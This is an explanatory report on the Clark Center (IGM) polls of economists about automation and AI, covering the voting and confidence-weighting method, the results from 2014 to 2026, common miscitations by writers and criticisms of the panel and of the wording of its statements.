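# How the Clark Center (IGM) economist polls are cited and criticized in debates about AI and the economy

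## How the polls work and what they have found on automation and AI

The Clark Center for Global Markets at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business runs two standing panels of academic economists, one American and one European. It sends them short statements about economic policy and publishes how many agree. The polls used to be named after the Initiative on Global Markets (IGM), so older writing calls them the IGM polls. Since 2014, several statements have been about automation and AI. Journalists, economists and writers on AI cite the results as evidence of what economists expect. Critics object to the choice of panelists and the wording of the statements.

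The two panels together have over 80 economists, according to the Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel*. They vote on AI occasionally, and in the second half of 2026 the American members also voted on Social Security taxes and city-run grocery stores in New York. According to the Initiative on Global Markets (2014), the US panel's members were all senior faculty at the most elite American research universities, and the organizers sought a mix of fields, regions, ages and party loyalties. They argued that about 40 opinions are enough to reflect a wider population if the sample is representative of it. That condition matters because they selected members for eminence rather than at random.

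Anyone may suggest a statement, and many suggestions come from the panelists. Chicago faculty members usually email a draft to the panel, and a handful of economists reply with clarifications. The faculty members then decide the final wording. Panelists vote electronically at a time that suits them, and they can consult whatever they like beforehand and attach a comment.

Economists can choose from five substantive answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", with "uncertain" in the middle. An economist who knows the subject but finds the evidence ambiguous should vote "uncertain", while one who feels unqualified to judge should choose "no opinion". The Clark Center lists those who never respond separately, as "did not answer". Since September 2022 it has used only two words for the size of an effect, neither of them defined by a number. "Measurable" means the direction is clear,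 and "substantial" means the effect is big enough to make a difference "that matters for the behavior involved".

### From votes to percentages

Each voter also gives a confidence score of up to 10. The center publishes two charts for every statement, a plain count of the responses and a version that weights each vote by its score:

$$\text{weighted share of an answer} = \frac{\text{summed confidence of those who chose it}}{\text{summed confidence of everyone who voted}}$$

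A "no opinion" has no score, so it drops out of the weighted chart together with the missing answers.

The Clark Center's *AI and Productivity Growth*, a 2023 poll of its 41-member US panel, lists every vote and score, so readers can recalculate the result. Its first statement was that ten years of AI use would substantially raise the growth of income per person over the following two decades.

| Answer | Panelists | Share of all 41 | Summed confidence | Weighted share |
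|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 18 | 44% | 79 | 46% |
| Uncertain | 19 | 46% | 87 | 50% |
| Disagree | 1 | 2% | 7 | 4% |
| Did not answer | 3 | 7% | none | none |

The scores total 173, so agreement is 79/173, or 46%. Only one economist, William Nordhaus of Yale, disagreed, with a confidence of 7.

When votes are weighted by confidence, one panelist can count as much as several others. Caroline Hoxby of Stanford voted "uncertain" with a confidence of 10, explaining, "I am confident that this is uncertain." Her vote weighed as much as the combined votes of five colleagues who agreed with scores of 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3. Hoxby was rating how sure she was of her answer, but some panelists use the scale differently. Christian Leuz of Chicago Booth agreed with the same statement in the European poll but gave himself a 2 because he thought the range of possible effects was wide, so his score was closer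 to a rating of a forecast's precision.

For the eight statements on automation and AI that have a full list of votes, weighting moves the agreeing share by at most about two percentage points from an equal count of those who voted. Leaving out panelists who did not vote can change the share more. In the 2023 European poll, 17 of 50 panelists agreed with the growth statement, which is 34% of the panel but 42% of the weighted vote.

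### The polls from 2014 to 2026

The same calculation gives the weighted results for February 2014 and, using the votes in the Clark Center's *Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, for the US panel in September 2017. The votes for Europe in 2023 come from the European edition of the center's *AI and Productivity Growth*. For later polls, the center reports the weighted figures itself in two columns, *AI and Growth* (written in late 2025) and *AI, Jobs, and Education. What Next?* (on a May 2026 poll).

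For two polls, this report relies on individual answers and remarks. Chicago Booth Review's *How Will A.I. Change the Labor Market?* printed six votes from the two panels in a 2023 poll on earnings, education and inequality. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *How Will A.I. Change the Labor Market?* (2023) dates that article to November 10. David Autor (2022), an MIT economist and member of the US panel, described the Europeans who voted in the 2017 poll as "somewhat less pessimistic" than the Americans.

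| Date | Panel | Statement (operative words quoted) | Weighted result; "agree" includes "strongly agree" (single votes and remarks in italics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2014 | US | "Advancing automation has not historically reduced employment in the United States." | 88% agree, 8% uncertain, 4% disagree |
| February 2014 | US | Information technology and automation are "a central reason why median wages have been stagnant" over the previous decade, although productivity rose | 42.5% agree, 29.5% uncertain, 28% disagree |
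| September 2017 | US | With labor market institutions and job training held fixed, robots and AI are "likely to increase substantially the number of workers" in advanced economies "who are unemployed for long periods" | 43% agree, 31% uncertain, 26% disagree |
| September 2017 | US | The benefits are likely to be "large enough that they could be used to compensate" workers who lose substantially | 89% agree, 11% uncertain |
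| 2017 | Europe | The same two statements | *Autor: "somewhat less pessimistic" than the US panel* |
| 2023 | US and Europe | AI use over the coming ten years will bring "a substantial increase in the growth rates of real per capita income" in Western Europe and the US "over the subsequent two decades" | US: 46% agree, 50% uncertain, 4% disagree. Europe: 42%, 53%, 5% |
| 2023 | US and Europe | AI's effect on those growth rates will be "substantially bigger" than the internet's over the past two decades | US: 20% agree, 69% uncertain, 11% disagree. Europe: 15%, 76%, 9% |
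| 2023 | US and Europe | Ten years of AI use will bring "a negative impact on the earnings potential of substantial numbers of high-skilled workers" | *Christopher Udry agreed, Antoinette Schoar was uncertain* |
| 2023 | US and Europe | It will bring "substantially greater uncertainty about the likely returns to investment in education" | *Judith Chevalier and Leuz agreed* |
| 2023 | US and Europe | It is likely to have "a measurable impact in increasing income inequality" | *Daron Acemoglu agreed, Kjetil Storesletten was uncertain* |
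| Late 2025 | US and Europe | AI adoption will bring a "substantial increase" in the same income growth rates "over the next ten years" | US: 46% agree, 47% uncertain, 8% disagree. Europe: 44%, 50%, 6% |
| Late 2025 | Europe | AI adoption will bring "a substantial increase in the unemployment rates" of the same countries within ten years | *Patrick Honohan expected some rise, Ricardo Reis saw little evidence of a long-run link* |
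| May 2026 | US | AI use will bring "a substantial increase in the unemployment rates in advanced countries" within ten years | 9% agree, almost two-thirds uncertain, 25% disagree |
| May 2026 | US | The 2023 statement on high-skilled earnings, word for word | 51% agree, 36% uncertain, 13% disagree |
| May 2026 | US | The 2023 statement on returns to education, word for word | 69% agree |

Between the 2017 and 2023 polls, the Clark Center also asked each panel whether autonomous cars would raise average welfare as much in a decade as smartphones had in the previous decade.

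The economists came close to unanimity on two statements, and neither is a forecast of what AI will do to jobs. The first concerns automation's past effect on employment. Nancy Stokey of Chicago reasoned in 2014 that if automation destroyed employment, two centuries of it would have left almost nobody at work. Some of the agreement applied only to the long run. Autor, who strongly agreed, added, "Temporarily yes. Over the long run, no." The companion statement on wages split the panel, partly over the word "central". Barry Eichengreen of Berkeley, who was uncertain, said technology was one reason among others, and Janet Currie of Princeton thought rising health care costs might matter more for the median worker.

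The other near-consensus, from 2017, is that the gains from automation *could* pay to compensate the workers who lose from it. About ten of the 33 Americans who agreed left comments doubting that those workers would in fact get the money. Anil Kashyap of Chicago Booth pointed to the poor record of American aid for workers who lose jobs to trade. The European comments published by the Clark Center are blunter. Kevin O'Rourke of Oxford wrote "Kaldor-Hicks: seriously?", a reference to the textbook test that counts a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. The 89% agreement is therefore a judgment about the size of the gains and does not show that economists expect displaced workers to be fully compensated.

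The 2023 comparison with the internet is also easy to misread. Acemoglu, Autor and Steven Kaplan of Chicago Booth were uncertain whether AI would raise growth substantially, yet all three agreed that it would raise growth substantially more than the internet had. Those answers are consistent if one thinks the internet did little for measured growth. Richard Thaler of Chicago Booth shared that low estimate of the internet but drew the opposite conclusion about AI. If the internet and smartphones together "did not move the needle", he asked, why should AI? An economist's vote on this statement therefore depends as much on their view of the internet's effect on growth as on their view of AI.

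### How the answers have moved

Overall responses on growth have hardly changed. Weighted US agreement was 46% in both 2023 and late 2025, and weighted European agreement rose from 42% to 44%. US disagreement rose from 4% to 8%.

The two statements covered different periods, though. The 2023 statement covered growth in the two decades after the next ten years. Eichengreen gave the dates as 2033 to 2053 and agreed, because earlier general-purpose technologies had taken about that long to spread. The 2025 statement covered roughly 2025 to 2035. An economist who expected no effect before 2033 could agree with the first statement but would have to disagree with the second, so the unchanged 46% suggests somewhat more optimism about timing.

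It is hard to tell how much more, because some panelists seem to have had the nearer period in mind already, so the change in wording may have made little difference to them. Eric Maskin of Harvard was uncertain in 2023 because he thought a very substantial increase might take longer than ten years, although the statement allowed for thirty. Nicholas Bloom of Stanford strongly disagreed in the European poll with a confidence of 10, partly because he thought ten years was far too fast for any invention to change GDP.

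Olivier Blanchard of the Peterson Institute, a Washington research organization, changed his position most clearly. In 2023 he was uncertain, with a confidence of 7, and warned that apparent breakthroughs do not always show up in measured productivity. In late 2025 he agreed with the statement. He gave better than even odds that AI would add at least half a percentage point to productivity growth, but noted that output growth might not rise by as much. Reis, of the London School of Economics, had also been uncertain in 2023. In his comment on the later poll, listed with the European responses, he put the gain in productivity growth at 0.6 to 1.3 points and called that significant. These estimates show how a panelist may interpret the word "substantial" in the statement.

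Acemoglu's position is harder to place. The center's columnist put him among the minority who thought a substantial effect unlikely, and quoted his remark that applications able to raise productivity "aren't around yet". The columnist omitted the comment's opening words, "Huge uncertainty", which appear on the response page of the Clark Center's *AI and Growth* poll.

Turnover on the panel also makes the polls harder to compare. Of the 45 US panelists the Clark Center listed with its May 2026 poll, ten were not on the list for the 2023 growth poll. One of them is Chad Syverson of Chicago Booth, who studies productivity and wrote in late 2025 that he expected substantial gains. Six earlier members were no longer listed, including Angus Deaton and Bengt Holmström, who had both agreed in 2023. A stable total can therefore hide changes of opinion in both directions, and only the votes of economists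 who answered both polls show whether anyone changed their mind.

Economists' answers about unemployment appear to have changed sharply. In 2017, 43% of the weighted US vote agreed that robots and AI would substantially raise long-term unemployment. In May 2026 (date confirmed in Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market*, 2026), only 9% agreed that AI would substantially raise unemployment rates. Disagreement stayed at about a quarter, and the "uncertain" share roughly doubled.

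Much of the difference between the 2017 and 2026 results is probably due to the wording of the statements. The 2017 version told panelists to hold labor market institutions and job training fixed, which meant assuming that governments and schools would not adapt. Honohan, of Trinity College Dublin, complained that this biased the question toward unemployment. Larry Samuelson of Yale agreed with the statement with a confidence of 8, but wrote that suitable institutions and retraining could soften the effect significantly. The 2026 version dropped the assumption, set a ten-year limit and asked about the overall unemployment rate, which can stay flat while more people spend a long time out of work.

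The comments from 2026 suggest that the panel is still worried. Aaron Edlin of Berkeley wrote that past innovations had not raised unemployment, "But this time could be different." Hilary Hoynes, also of Berkeley, was more confident that inequality would rise than that unemployment would. James Stock of Harvard thought labor force participation (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one) was more likely to fall than unemployment was to rise. Economists with these views can vote "uncertain" or "disagree" and still expect serious harm to workers.

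The statement on high-skilled earnings would allow the cleanest comparison between the 2023 and 2026 polls, because its wording did not change. In 2026, a bare majority (51%) agreed that AI will hurt the earnings of substantial numbers of high-skilled workers. Comments on the Clark Center page give some idea of views in 2023. Acemoglu saw no evidence then that AI was succeeding at high-skilled tasks; in 2026 he was still uncertain but made an exception for coding. Kaplan recalled in 2023 that spreadsheets had increased the demand for financial analysts.

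José Scheinkman of Columbia University sounds less relaxed about AI's effect on workers than he did in 2023, when he expected AI to spread more slowly than the hype implied and so take longer to reach large numbers of skilled workers. In May 2026, commenting on the returns to education, he wrote that demand for workers entering the labor force had dropped in many sectors that AI affects.

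## How journalists, economists and AI writers cite the results

Few readers see the vote lists and comments behind a poll. Most see a sentence in a newspaper, paper or blog, whose writer has usually shortened the poll statement and kept only one or two of the percentages. These citations tend to go wrong in one of four ways. Writers present a vote about the past as a forecast, overlook the "uncertain" votes, treat one panel as the whole profession, or treat unemployment as the only measure of harm to workers.

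### Turning a vote about the past into a forecast

According to the vote list in the Clark Center's *Robots*, 34 of the 45 US panelists agreed in February 2014 that automation "has not historically reduced employment in the United States". The Washington Examiner's *Economists*, a news report on the poll, opened by claiming that robots "aren't coming for our jobs" and later paraphrased the statement without the word "historically".

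The panelists' later votes show how little the forecast follows from the history. Of those 34 economists, 28 voted again in September 2017 on a statement about the future. Twelve agreed that robots and AI would substantially increase long-term unemployment, eight were uncertain and eight disagreed. The 2017 statement was easier to agree with because it held training and institutions fixed. Still, Angus Deaton strongly agreed with the 2014 statement and agreed with the 2017 one, with a confidence of 8 both times. In his Clark Center comment, he said he did not expect to see the policies needed to prevent the unemployment.

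The Examiner's opening line also claimed that robots are "probably lowering our wages". The panel had voted on whether technology was a central reason for *stagnant* wages, and 15 of the 45 agreed. Later in the article, the reporter included that share and the doubts of Janet Currie and Steven Kaplan, so readers who got that far could correct the claim.

There are few clear citations of the polls by writers on AI risk. The fullest are in two essays the blogger Scott Alexander wrote a year apart, which drew nearly opposite conclusions from the American panel. In *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), he reported that most economists at the conference thought technological unemployment was already happening. A friend pointed out that economists who go to AI conferences might be a biased sample, so Alexander checked the panel. He was surprised to find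 that economists were uncertain but leaned toward that view. His description fits the panel's 2014 vote on wages but not its vote on employment, so he was probably looking at the wage chart.

In Slate Star Codex's *Technological Unemployment* (2018), Alexander used both 2014 votes. One of his four reasons for thinking there was little sign of technological unemployment yet was that most economists seemed to doubt it was possible in the long term, but the votes he had shown by that point covered past employment and wages. He then turned to the 2017 European poll, which did concern the future, and concluded that economists were "genuinely divided".

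Alexander also noticed the word "could" in the vote on compensation, where 93% of European economists with an opinion agreed that the gains from robots could compensate the losers. He joked that in his own imaginary survey, 100% agreed that this would never happen. His remark that economists "really have no idea about any of this" goes too far, since he had just reported two nearly unanimous votes. He didn't use the polls in either essay to argue that economists were missing something about AI, and in 2018 he found them reassuring about the present but not about the future.

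### Losing track of the "uncertain" votes

The 2014 vote on wages has been cited with two different sets of numbers. The Washington Examiner reported that a third of the economists agreed and just under a fifth disagreed. In *Will robots take our jobs?*, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi (2016) wrote that 43% "of those polled" agreed and only 28% disagreed. The Examiner counted all 45 panelists, while Vardi used the confidence-weighted shares.

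Weighting explains little of the gap in agreement. Of the 37 economists who gave a substantive answer, 15 agreed, or 41%. Most of the gap comes from leaving out the eight panelists who had no opinion or did not answer, whom "those polled" would normally include. Vardi also left out the roughly 30% who were uncertain, which makes the panel look split into two sides with one ahead. Although his article was about jobs, he cited the vote on wages but not the one on employment.

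Autor, a member of the panel, overstated one of its results in a 2022 paper. He opened with the public's worry that digital technology is increasing inequality, and wrote that survey data "confirm that academic economists share this worry". His evidence was that 35 to 40% of leading US economists had agreed with the 2017 statement on robots and AI. That statement was about long-term unemployment, which is only one route to inequality. Sixteen of the 42 panelists agreed with it and 21 were uncertain or disagreed, so the vote shows only that a sizable minority shared a related worry. Autor was one of the nine who disagreed; he had not yet seen evidence "that this time is different".

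The May 2026 poll could be misread in the opposite way. A journalist could accurately report that less than a tenth of the weighted vote agreed that AI would substantially raise unemployment. Most readers would conclude that the other economists had ruled it out, when most of them were uncertain. None of the press reports described here makes this mistake outright. The Clark Center's own column on the 2025 growth poll comes closest, where it shortens a quotation from Daron Acemoglu.

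Duncan Weldon avoided the problem in the August 2026 Chicago Booth Review. The headline was that even economists aren't sure what AI will do to the job market, and Weldon gave all three shares. This is a favorable example because the school that runs the poll also publishes the magazine, and the article is an edited version of a column from the Clark Center's website. The headline fits some of the votes better than others. Far more of the panel expected harm to the earnings of high-skilled workers than disagreed. Weldon reported that vote too, but anyone who read only the headline would miss it.

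### Taking one panel for the profession

Alexander was joking when he called the American panel "all the economists in the world", but many writers put "economists" in a headline when they mean about 40 professors at a handful of American universities. An Australian poll shows how much that can matter.

In October 2017 the Economic Society of Australia (ESA) put the two statements from September to its own National Economic Panel, changing only the place from advanced countries to Australia. The ESA's *Robots, artificial intelligence and the 'future of work'* (2017) lists 33 named responses. Nineteen economists disagreed with the statement on long-term unemployment, eight were uncertain and six agreed.

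Jeff Borland, in *Robots, Artificial Intelligence and the 'Future of Work'*, a commentary on the results, compared them with the American vote. Borland, an economist at the University of Melbourne, took the Australian shares from those who answered and the American shares from the whole panel, including five people who had no opinion or did not answer. Putting both on the same footing changes the figures a little:

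| Long-term unemployment will rise substantially | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 33 who answered | 18% | 24% | 58% |
| US in Borland's comparison, all 42 panelists | 38% | 29% | 21% |
| US, 37 who voted | 43% | 32% | 24% |

The contrast still holds, and it is larger when measured by agreement. Borland also used different methods for the two statements. He put American agreement on compensation at 88%, close to the weighted result, but the method he used for unemployment would have given 79%.

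Borland suggested that more of the Americans had taken seriously the instruction to hold training and institutions fixed, and that Australians were more optimistic because they had not been through the Great Recession. The difference in country may also have mattered. James Morley, who strongly disagreed with the poll statement, argued that most displaced Australian workers live in large, dynamic cities rather than in an equivalent of the American Rust Belt. That is a reason to expect less unemployment in Australia, but not in the United States.

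So reporters in Sydney and Chicago could have written opposite headlines about "economists" that autumn, each citing a real poll. Smaller panels widen the range further. *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, by Chandar, describes a Wall Street Journal survey of 15 economists, including Chandar. Five expected AI to cause a net loss of jobs, eight expected no change and two expected net growth. A third therefore expected job losses, compared with 9% of the Clark Center's US vote for a substantial rise in unemployment. Some of the gap must come from the wording of the questions, since a net loss of jobs can be small.

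### Treating unemployment as the measure of harm

Borland opened his commentary by reporting that respondents thought technology should have a relatively limited effect on Australia's labor market and income distribution. The panel had voted on long-term unemployment and on whether the gains could cover the losers' wages, but not on the income distribution. Several economists who rejected the forecast of unemployment expected other problems for workers. Deborah Cobb-Clark, for example, thought robots might leave people without work in ways that do not count as unemployment. Paul Frijters, who also rejected it, expected few displaced workers but thought any large group of them would end up in hidden unemployment or outside the labor force.

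Jason Potts (2017) of RMIT University, in a second commentary with the same title, treated the vote as being about whether robots and AI are net substitutes for labor. But an economist could believe that they are and still disagree with the poll's statement, expecting displaced workers to retire early or take worse jobs. Potts did warn that the poll was "somewhat of a Rorschach test", because phrases such as "for long periods" left so much to each economist's prior views.

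In the American poll, Robert Shimer of Chicago disagreed with the 2017 statement because he expected some workers' wages and labor force participation to fall but unemployment to stay the same. A headline that reported only his vote would make him seem optimistic. Chicago Booth Review's *If Robots Take Our Jobs, Will They Make It Up to Us?*, a report on the 2017 European poll, handled this better by describing the panel as divided and including Jan Eeckhout's warning that falling wages and job satisfaction could drive people out of work altogether without raising the unemployment rate.

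In comments on the Clark Center's May 2026 poll, Erik Hurst of Chicago Booth wrote that technologies that displace labor have historically reduced labor force participation rather than raised unemployment. Kenneth Judd of Stanford expected many workers to suffer "substantial wage loss" and some older ones to retire earlier than planned. Richard Schmalensee of MIT thought there could be a lot of underemployment.

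A separate 2026 survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, gives an idea of how much job loss a writer can miss by citing only unemployment forecasts. It asked academic economists, among others, what would happen if AI surpassed humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), the economists forecast that US unemployment would rise from 4% to 6% by 2050, while labor force participation would fall from 62.6% to 55%. The share of adults with a job would then drop from about 60% to 52%, and lower participation would account for almost nine-tenths of that drop. Some of the fall in participation would come from an ageing population anyway. Even so, in *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, the survey's organizers equate the lower participation rate with roughly 10 million fewer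 jobs.

### The case for citing the polls

Anil Kashyap, one of the project's leaders, explained its purpose in a Reuters column that the Pakistani newspaper Dawn carried. He thought the media and politics made economists look more divided than they were, and that many more issues were settled than most people realized. As an example, he noted that 93% of the panelists disagreed that the gold standard could improve price stability or employment. On a subject like that, a poll is better evidence than an interview, because a reporter can nearly always find a dissenter to quote.

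The polls are also unusually easy to check because they publish each economist's votes and comments by name. Readers can follow 28 economists from 2014 to 2017 and see that Autor had voted against the view he later attributed to his colleagues, which an anonymous survey would not allow. Some economists use the comments to qualify their votes. In 2017, William Nordhaus strongly disagreed that long-term unemployment would rise, but only "for at least the next 20 years"; after that, he wrote, it would depend on how AI evolved. Mistakes are visible as well. Autor's 2017 vote on compensation has a note that he misread the question and had meant to agree strongly.

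When the Initiative on Global Markets added ten economists to the panel, it invited the original members to say where they would now vote differently. It printed those revotes below the original votes and did not change the charts, so a writer who cites an old chart is citing what the panel thought at the time.

Fixed wording made the Australian comparison possible. It also allows comparisons over time when the Clark Center reuses a statement exactly, as it did in 2026 with two statements from 2023. But the center sometimes changes the wording. Its late-2025 statement on unemployment was about the "adoption" of AI in the US and Western Europe, while its May 2026 statement was about the "use" of AI in advanced countries. These changes are small, but anyone comparing the two votes should mention them.

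The Reuters column also described an analysis of the panel's early votes by Roger Gordon and Gordon Dahl of the University of California, San Diego. They found close to full consensus on questions with a large economic literature, more disagreement on the rest, and no sign of opposing camps. The automation polls show a similar pattern, since panelists nearly agree on the history of employment but differ widely on how AI will affect it. If Gordon and Dahl are right, the large "uncertain" shares reflect how little evidence economists have about AI so far, and a writer who omits them leaves out the most informative part of the result.

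Consensus has limits as evidence. Paul Krugman accepted that economists share a large body of knowledge, but argued that they are divided and biased on how policy should respond to booms and busts. Kashyap said the conventional wisdom on currency controls and asset bubbles had shifted since the 2008 financial crisis. He said he had been "firmly in the consensus" on bubbles.

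## Criticism of the panel, the missing answers and the wording

Agreement among economists is weaker evidence if they were already alike, and the panelists have a lot in common. Sievertsen and Smith (2022), in *Male and female voices in economics*, counted 53 US panelists from only nine institutions. These panelists had earned their PhDs at 13 universities, and 76% of them came from the top four. The European panel was a bit more varied, with 51 members from 29 institutions. Critics also object to the missing answers and to the wording of the statements, which is the most serious problem for the AI polls.

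### A narrow panel

In 2023 the US panel had 35 men and six women, with an average age of 61, according to the Economics Observatory, a British website that explains economic research. Most panelists were best known for work in fields other than AI or long-run growth.

The panels do include some specialists, and in 2023 they were more doubtful about growth than their colleagues. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, who study automation, were uncertain, as was Pete Klenow of Stanford, who studies growth. William Nordhaus, who has worked on long-run growth for decades, disagreed, and Nicholas Bloom, who studies innovation, strongly disagreed. Five people are too few to show how a whole panel of specialists would vote, and Chad Syverson, who joined later, was optimistic. But these votes give no reason to think that more specialists would have made the 2023 result more optimistic.

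The other panelists seem to have known that the subject was unfamiliar to them. Their average confidence on the 2023 growth statement was 4.6 in the US and 5.0 in Europe, compared with 5.9 across the 241 earlier questions that Kozlowski and Van Gunten (2023) studied in *Are economists overconfident?*. They found that panelists were about 0.9 points more confident in their own fields, and less confident on questions that divided the panel.

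Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, accused the panel of political bias in *IGM, Economic Consensus, and Partisan Bias*, published on Bet On It. He was answering Justin Wolfers of the University of Michigan, who had called the panel "ideologically diverse" and cited its frequent agreement as proof that pundits exaggerate economists' disputes. Caplan also thought economists agreed more than people realized, but the list of members looked heavily Democratic to him. When he asked Anil Kashyap about the members' politics, he learned that there was no public data.

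One of Wolfers's main examples was a poll on the Obama administration's stimulus. In it, 92% of the panel agreed that the stimulus had reduced unemployment, and more than half thought its benefits exceeded its costs. Caplan replied that a panel of non-experts with two Democrats for every Republican would have given much the same answers.

His impression of the membership has some support. Van Gunten, Martin and Teplitskiy (2016), in *Consensus, Polarization, and Alignment in the Economics Profession*, checked the panelists' CVs and found that ten had served in Democratic administrations and two in Republican ones. Another four were senior fellows at the Hoover Institution, which the researchers classed as conservative. The two main studies of whether panelists' political leanings affect their votes seem to disagree.

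Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, analyzed the panel's answers to 80 questions up to October 2012. Only 6% of responses took the opposite side from the panel's prevailing view, and on 32 questions none did. Gordon and Dahl also looked for groups of panelists who voted alike, but found only three or four loners. On questions where a free-market economist might answer differently from a more interventionist one, they found no sign that the same panelists kept giving the free-market answer.

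Gordon and Dahl used cluster analysis, which is good at finding separate camps. Van Gunten and colleagues applied principal components analysis to the answers to nearly 200 questions. This method finds the line along which people's answers vary most, so it can also detect a spectrum with many people in the middle. They found one running from free-market to interventionist views. It explained 10 to 12% of the variation in answers, more than they got in any of 1,000 random reshufflings of the data. Panelists' party ties and current departments together accounted for 43% of the differences in where they stood on it. Van Gunten (2023), in *Mapping economists’ belief spaces using survey data*, later found a similar pattern in a representative survey of economists.

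Caplan was therefore right that politics shows up in the votes, but it does so mainly on subjects like the minimum wage, bailouts and the stimulus. According to Kozlowski and Van Gunten, the 2016 study found little relation between ideology and the panel's answers on automation and the labor market. The study's data end in May 2016, and AI may have become a more partisan subject since then.

Caplan wanted the organizers to disclose panelists' political allegiances and perhaps reweight the votes to match the public's. He also suggested asking about policies that politicians would start debating in five or ten years, since economists find it harder to be objective about recent events. The AI polls come close to this second remedy, because economists have little to defend when they judge a statement about growth in the 2030s and 2040s.

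Critics also complain that the organizers pick easy questions. On 30% of the items that Van Gunten and colleagues studied, no panelist took the opposite side from the most common answer. Some of these items, such as the one on whether investors can predict the stock market, seemed meant to teach textbook economics. Bet On It's *An Amazing Consensus among Economists* makes a similar criticism of Gordon and Dahl's conclusions, and objects to treating a hand-picked panel as the whole profession. The 2014 statement on automation's past effect on employment is arguably one of the easy items, but the forecasts about AI are not.

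### Missing answers

In the AI polls from 2023 on that have a full list of members, between 7% and 22% of the panel did not answer. Counting all the missing panelists as agreeing rather than disagreeing would raise the share of the panel that agrees by 7 to 22 percentage points, depending on the poll.

| Poll and statement | Did not answer | Agreement among voters | Range if the missing had all voted one way |
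|---|---|---|---|
| US 2023, growth | 3 of 41 | 47% | 44% to 51% |
| Europe 2023, growth | 11 of 50 | 44% | 34% to 56% |
| Europe late 2025, growth | 7 of 49 | 44% | 38% to 52% |
| US May 2026, unemployment | 4 of 45 | 9% | 8% to 17% |
| US May 2026, high-skilled earnings | 4 of 45 | 51% | 46% to 55% |

The first two rows use plain counts. The other rows start from the weighted results and treat missing panelists as if they had voted with average confidence.

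Few US panelists expect a substantial rise in unemployment, and that finding would hold even if everyone who did not answer had expected one. The bare majority on high-skilled earnings could disappear if all the missing answers had gone the other way, and the European growth result for 2023 could have been anything from a third to a clear majority. Nine of the 41 panelists did not answer the 2023 US labor poll, which makes it harder to compare with the 2026 poll.

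The missing panelists would almost certainly have split in their answers. Gordon and Dahl found that non-response was unrelated to the type of question and concluded that people skip polls when they are busy. Some absences fit that explanation. Antoinette Schoar of MIT, for example, missed the 2023 growth poll but answered the labor one.

The 2023 US polls give weak evidence that economists with no firm view may be more likely to skip a poll, which would make the panel look more decided in the published results than it is. Six economists voted in the growth poll but not in the labor poll, and five of them were uncertain about growth, compared with half of all voters in the growth poll. Six voters picked at random from that poll would include at least five uncertain ones about 9% of the time, so this may well be luck.

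How "uncertain" votes are counted can matter far more than missing answers. The Economics Observatory compared the panel's answers with those of 100 members of the American public, and counted "uncertain", "no opinion" and missing answers as giving no opinion. On the 2023 growth statement, 46% of the experts gave an opinion, and 96% of those agreed. (The vote list shows 18 out of 19, or 95%.) Among the public, 43% gave an opinion, and 51% of those agreed. The method suits a study of who holds opinions, but quoting the 96% alone would make a panel that was half uncertain look nearly unanimous.

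### Confidence weighting

The case for weighting answers by confidence is that panelists who know more should count for more. Confidence scores do partly reflect knowledge: Gordon and Dahl found that they rose with expertise and were more than a point higher on questions with a large academic literature than on questions with none.

Confidence scores also depend on who is voting. In the same analysis, panelists with PhDs from Chicago reported about 1.5 points more confidence than similar panelists with PhDs from Berkeley. Kozlowski and Van Gunten found that on the most politically charged questions, the most ideological fifth of the panel was 1.2 points more confident than the least ideological fifth, a bigger difference than the one for expertise. There was no clear difference on the least charged questions, so ideology is probably a minor problem for the AI polls.

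Gender has had the most attention. Sarsons and Xu (2021), in *Confidence Men?*, found that women on the US panel were less confident than men, and traced the gap to questions outside their fields. In the passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The gender confidence gap in economics* (2021), they put the average difference in confidence scores at 0.22 points. About a fifth of all answers were "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree", and women were 7.3 percentage points less likely than men to give one of these.

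Sievertsen and Smith used 18,990 observations from both panels and found a larger gap in confidence, 0.46 points. They found significant differences among both experts and non-experts. Men were also 9.4 percentage points more likely to give an opinion. *The gender gap in expert voices* (2024), the published version of the study, found that this held for topics both inside and outside the panelists' fields. Sievertsen and Smith suggested in the Economics Observatory's *How can we give women equal voice in economics?* that the organizers consider dropping the weights, which favor men's opinions.

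The argument that weighting votes by confidence reduces women's influence holds for the 2023 European votes on AI and growth, but not for the US votes. Women cast 23% of the European votes and had 20% of the weight. In the US they cast 13% of the votes and had 16% of the weight, mostly because Caroline Hoxby answered "uncertain" with a confidence of 10.

Hoxby's score also decided which answer came first in the weighted US vote, where "uncertain" led "agree" by 87 points to 79. If she had given herself a 1, as Richard Thaler did for the same answer, "agree" would have led by 79 to 78. Readers can't tell from the weighted result that the order depends on how one person used the scale.

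Weighting answers by confidence usually lowers the share of "uncertain". Sievertsen and Smith found an average confidence of 4.6 for "uncertain" answers and 8.0 for strong agreement or disagreement. But in both panels, the economists who were uncertain about the growth statement were about as confident as those who agreed with it, so weighting barely changed the result. The AI polls would lose little if the center dropped weighting, and a plain count with the number of missing panelists is easier to understand.

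### What counts as "substantial"

The main difficulty is the word "substantial." Antonio Fatás of INSEAD, a French business school, called it "key" in his comment on the European poll of late 2025. He thought growth would probably be higher, but not by much.

The Clark Center's 2022 definition ties the word to a difference that matters for the behavior involved. That makes sense for a tax on soft drinks, where the behavior is buying them. But the growth of a whole economy involves no single behavior, so each panelist has to choose a threshold.

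Olivier Blanchard's and Ricardo Reis's estimates in the same poll show where it might lie. Over ten years, Blanchard's lower bound of half a percentage point a year would leave productivity about 5% higher than otherwise, and Reis's range of 0.6 to 1.3 points would leave it 6% to 14% higher. Fatás could have expected a gain in that range and considered it small. "Agree" also has no upper limit, so an economist who expected ten times as much as Blanchard would cast the same vote.

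The word "substantial" also affects how to read "uncertain" votes. Karl Whelan of University College Dublin voted "uncertain" in 2023 because he didn't think anyone could know that the effect would be substantial, although he thought it was most likely positive. He would probably have agreed with a statement that used the center's milder word, "measurable". Asking one question with each word on the same topic would separate doubts about the effect's size from doubts about its direction.

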